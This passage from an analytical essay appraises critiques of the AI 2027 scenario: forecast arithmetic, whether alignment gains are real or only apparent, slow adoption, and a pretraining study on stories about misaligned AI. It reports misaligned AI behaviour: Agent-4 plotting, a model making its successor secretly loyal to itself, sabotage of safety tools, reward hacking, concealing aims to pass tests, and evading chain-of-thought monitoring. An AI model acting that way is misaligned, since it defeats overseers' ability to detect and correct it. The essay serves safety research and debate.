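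Marcus imagined eight conditions that the dark ending needs, including reliable agents, neuralese and particular political choices. He gave each a 5 per cent chance, which he considered generous, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. The chance of all eight happening is then about 4 in 100 billion. Under the same assumption, someone far more sympathetic to the story who gave each condition an 80 per cent chance would still get only about 17 per cent (0.8^8).

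But the steps in *AI 2027* share causes. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of the eight steps has a 95 per cent chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 50 per cent chance. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all eight happen is 44 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if the steps were independent.

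Forecasters can allow for this by estimating how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, though that is hard to do well. In the example, once seven steps have come true, research is almost certainly easy to automate, and the eighth step has about a 95 per cent chance. A forecaster who still gives it 80 per cent hasn't learned enough from the first seven. If a forecaster has allowed for the earlier steps and still gets a low answer by multiplying, critics have to say which estimate is too low and why.

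Marcus's own figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that his eight conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of all of them would be 5 per cent. He also doubted in 2025 that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year. By October 2026, according to METR, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, though how much is disputed. Someone who thought such agents were unlikely should now raise their estimates for the other technical steps, but they have much less reason to change their mind about what goals the models will have.

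Marcus says the entire scenario fails if any single step does. This is true of the exact story, but overseers could stop noticing misalignment for other reasons. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that companies adopt neuralese, a 20 per cent chance that they train models to think in an artificial language, and a 30 per cent chance that they train written reasoning to look nice until it reveals very little. If these are independent, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one happens, although a story about any particular one would probably be wrong.

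The same arithmetic casts doubt on the story's dates. A reader wrote an alternative timeline in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest all delay AI. The AI Futures Project replied that if each shock has a 30 per cent chance, none belongs in a most-likely story, yet at least one will probably happen. If the three shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 66 per cent.

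Max Harms made a similar point in his review for MIRI, calling the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He compared writing it to planning a building project by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, which usually makes people underestimate how long the project will take. He also thought surprises could delay AI more than they could speed it up.

These are good reasons to expect later dates than the story's, but a later start wouldn't by itself give overseers more time with Agent-4.

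### Does the story assume the misalignment it warns of?

AI 2027 stipulates that Agent-4 is misaligned, so Agent-4's plotting is not evidence that real training produces such models. The story can only show what might follow if training did produce them. Evidence for the premise has to come from elsewhere, such as Anthropic's experiment in which a model trained on real coding tasks began sabotaging safety tools.

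Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, agreed in an exchange with Kokotajlo that a world without competition, in which companies used their models only internally, would be risky. But he thought it more likely that several companies would release new models in quick succession. Each model would then differ much less from its predecessor than Agent-4 does from Agent-3, and would be more aligned if developers did their job right.

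Smaller steps should make it easier for one model to check the next, but there would be more of them. If a company takes six large steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault is 47 per cent. With thirty small steps at 2 per cent each, it is 45 per cent. Releasing models faster therefore helps only if the risk per step falls by a larger factor than the number of steps rises, or if developers later catch the faults they missed.

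*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* is more optimistic about reward hacking. According to the essay, a model that cheats usually knows it is doing wrong and admits it when asked. Companies can then use models to monitor their own cheating, which may be why people see less of it. The essay names the biggest objection to its view, which is that today's models may behave well only because they aren't yet capable enough to take over.

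Kokotajlo replied to Barak that developers don't have perfect tests for alignment and probably won't for some time. Their tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so models will probably appear more aligned while the misalignment that nobody can test for might be getting worse. He saw some reason to expect the worsening, because more reinforcement learning puts more pressure on whatever good character the model started with.

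Suppose an older model misbehaves 15 times in 1,000 tasks, 10 times in ways that the company's tests cover and 5 times in ways they don't. A newer model misbehaves 2 times in ways the tests cover and 15 times in ways they don't. The company sees misbehaviour fall by 80 per cent, although the total has risen from 15 to 17.

Barak and Kokotajlo should make different predictions about a test that nobody had thought of when the company trained the models. Researchers could keep several generations of models, invent tests for new kinds of misbehaviour, and run them on all the generations. Newer models should usually do better on these tests too if alignment is really improving, but the same or worse if only apparent alignment is improving. The researchers would have to choose the tests without looking at what had recently gone wrong. Otherwise they would mostly test for faults of the newest model,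 which would make it look worse than its predecessors.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Anthropic's newer models reasoned with less bias on a test that the company had kept out of training, which supports Barak. But the company's audits had missed how serious Mythos 5's faults were, as Kokotajlo would expect. New tests also can't settle the dispute if a model can always tell that it is being tested. To support Barak's view, the failures that people discover in ordinary use would also have to become rarer.

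### Slow adoption and time to correct mistakes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have far more time than these scenarios allow. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a technology like electricity. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions because both treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

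In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their economic argument on their blog, *AI as Normal Technology*, which they named after their original essay. After developers create a new ability, companies still have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. The original essay gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's own tests, but in hospitals missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make institutions cautious.

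Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to perform reliably in less important work long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. This caution should help people catch misalignment, because a system that takes commands too literally or lacks common sense would fail at that stage, while its mistakes could do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect auditing and monitoring to catch problems later.

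AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement, even though hospitals may hesitate to buy a sepsis tool. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. xAI also put Grok back into service soon after it called itself MechaHitler.

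In *AI 2027*, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to use its own model for research, and its staff already know how to use it. Later evidence supports *AI 2027* on this point. Anthropic, for example, let Claude lead about a quarter of its research and development work within six months. The wider economy can still change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Hospitals might take ten years to trust a model like Agent-3, while its developer takes only weeks to trust it with training the next model.

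Another weakness of the argument about early tests is that a model that understands its instructions but conceals its aims would pass the tests, even though one that misunderstands its instructions will probably fail in unimportant work. The AI Futures Project compares this to the difference between cybersecurity and espionage. Ordinary security assumes that the spam filter isn't working against its owner, but the CIA can't assume the same of its staff, however good its computer security is. The project agrees that control works while AI is close to human level, but doubts that it will work much beyond that.

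Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects that people shouldn't treat an uncertain danger as if they knew it didn't exist. Unlike an approaching asteroid, misalignment might also become harder to measure as models improve, and waiting for better evidence makes sense only while people can still get it.

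In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after talking to both groups. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within ten years. But Narayanan and Kapoor thought reaching it would require a long period of real-world feedback, while *AI 2027* expected it soon after AI automated AI research.

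They also agreed that AIs will continue to be misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations", and that people should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Both sides thought rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Kokotajlo and his colleagues on whether other safeguards can contain a model with undetected faults once it is much more capable than people.

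The statement's shared prediction that AI wouldn't be able to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI has already held up poorly. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan saw mounting evidence that agents could do certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Google had announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $917. Kapoor and Narayanan counted the experiment as further evidence, but complained that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody outside the company could check how much the agents had copied.

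The two groups said they were working on measurements that would show early which future was coming. It would help to agree on these in advance. The companion guide to the essay AI as Normal Technology says that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. If so, both sides could keep reading the same events as confirmation of their own views.

### Can stories teach models to misbehave?

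Language models learn from text that includes stories about AIs deceiving their makers. Training on many such stories might teach a model to behave the same way, in which case writers who warn about misalignment would be helping to cause it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four small language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions, with the AIs behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

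The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each a short scenario with two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had written them from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, based on Agent-4's work on Agent-5, the model chooses between making its successor loyal to the developers' spec and making it secretly loyal to the model itself. The questions were in two sets, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in only one of them.

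| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories about badly behaved AIs made the model only six points worse, and only in situations like those in the stories. Stories about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations. Removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples.

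Tice and colleagues next trained all four models to act as assistants. With a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had read the good stories. The model that had read the extra bad stories now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that later training may remove a bad habit more easily if the model has seen many examples of it. When they instead added bad stories late in the first stage of training, some of the harm lasted.

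AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), published before these results, mainly argued that later training shapes a model's values much more than the text it is first trained on. Claude was trained on plenty of science fiction but behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and its unintended habits, such as flattery, mostly come from what its later training rewarded. The project expected reinforcement learning to matter even more in future.

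The project also discussed an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often reward hacks. This made it reward hack more, but even simple further training on its behaviour removed most of the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* partly conflicts with this, because the gap between 34 and 9 per cent persisted after later training. But that later training included no reinforcement learning on hard tasks, so it didn't test the part of training that the project's argument depends on. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is very different from sabotaging a real project.

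The project's practical arguments are stronger. It called any one story "a drop in the ocean". In the experiment, the extra bad stories came to about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of training, so a 50,000-token story would have to appear 100,000 times to match that. If the problem proved serious, companies could leave such stories out of the training data. The project added that if bad stories can harm a model, good ones should help it, and the drop from 45 to 9 per cent has since borne this out.

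Scenarios may do more harm as sources of information. *AI 2027* describes honeypots, deception probes and the mistakes that give Agent-4 away. A model could use this information without identifying with Agent-4. Tice and colleagues also worry that detailed discussions of chain-of-thought monitoring could help a model work out when someone is reading its own chain of thought. They think filtering out such material may still be worthwhile.

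Stories also influence people. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* speeds up the race it warns about. In his view, it helps AI companies raise money by making superintelligence seem imminent, and its account of conflict between America and China encourages hawks in both countries. Scott Alexander hopes for the opposite effect. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he imagines developers considering neuralese and remembering it as "the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing". Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either.

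### Claims that people can check

The best argument for writing scenarios is that they force people to be specific about which model hides something, what its overseers notice, and how long they have to act. A general warning that misalignment may become hard to detect, by contrast, is compatible with almost any course of events.

Concrete detail also makes a story easier to attack. Alexander said the *AI 2027* team wanted to be concrete enough for people to say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own version. Taylor Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quotes this remark, says the scenario is way off, and makes rival predictions. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each of the story's predictions its own page, with evidence for and against, a status from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable", and a note on what would change that status.

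Some critics have bet money. Jan Kulveit will pay the AI Futures Project $800 if *AI 2027* turns out to be as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, and will receive $100 if it doesn't. The bet is due to be judged in April 2028. At those odds, it makes sense only for someone at least 89 per cent sure that the newer story will do worse. The project found that most of the other offers were in effect bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. It asked for bets on what would happen if there were an intelligence explosion, which would test more of the story than its date.

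A specific story can be useful even to people who think it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans. For example, they suggest that anyone who expects slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers concern what AI can do, so a government worried about the detection window would need similar triggers for oversight, such as a leading developer giving up readable reasoning in its models, or monitors missing more than a set share of the faults that testers plant.
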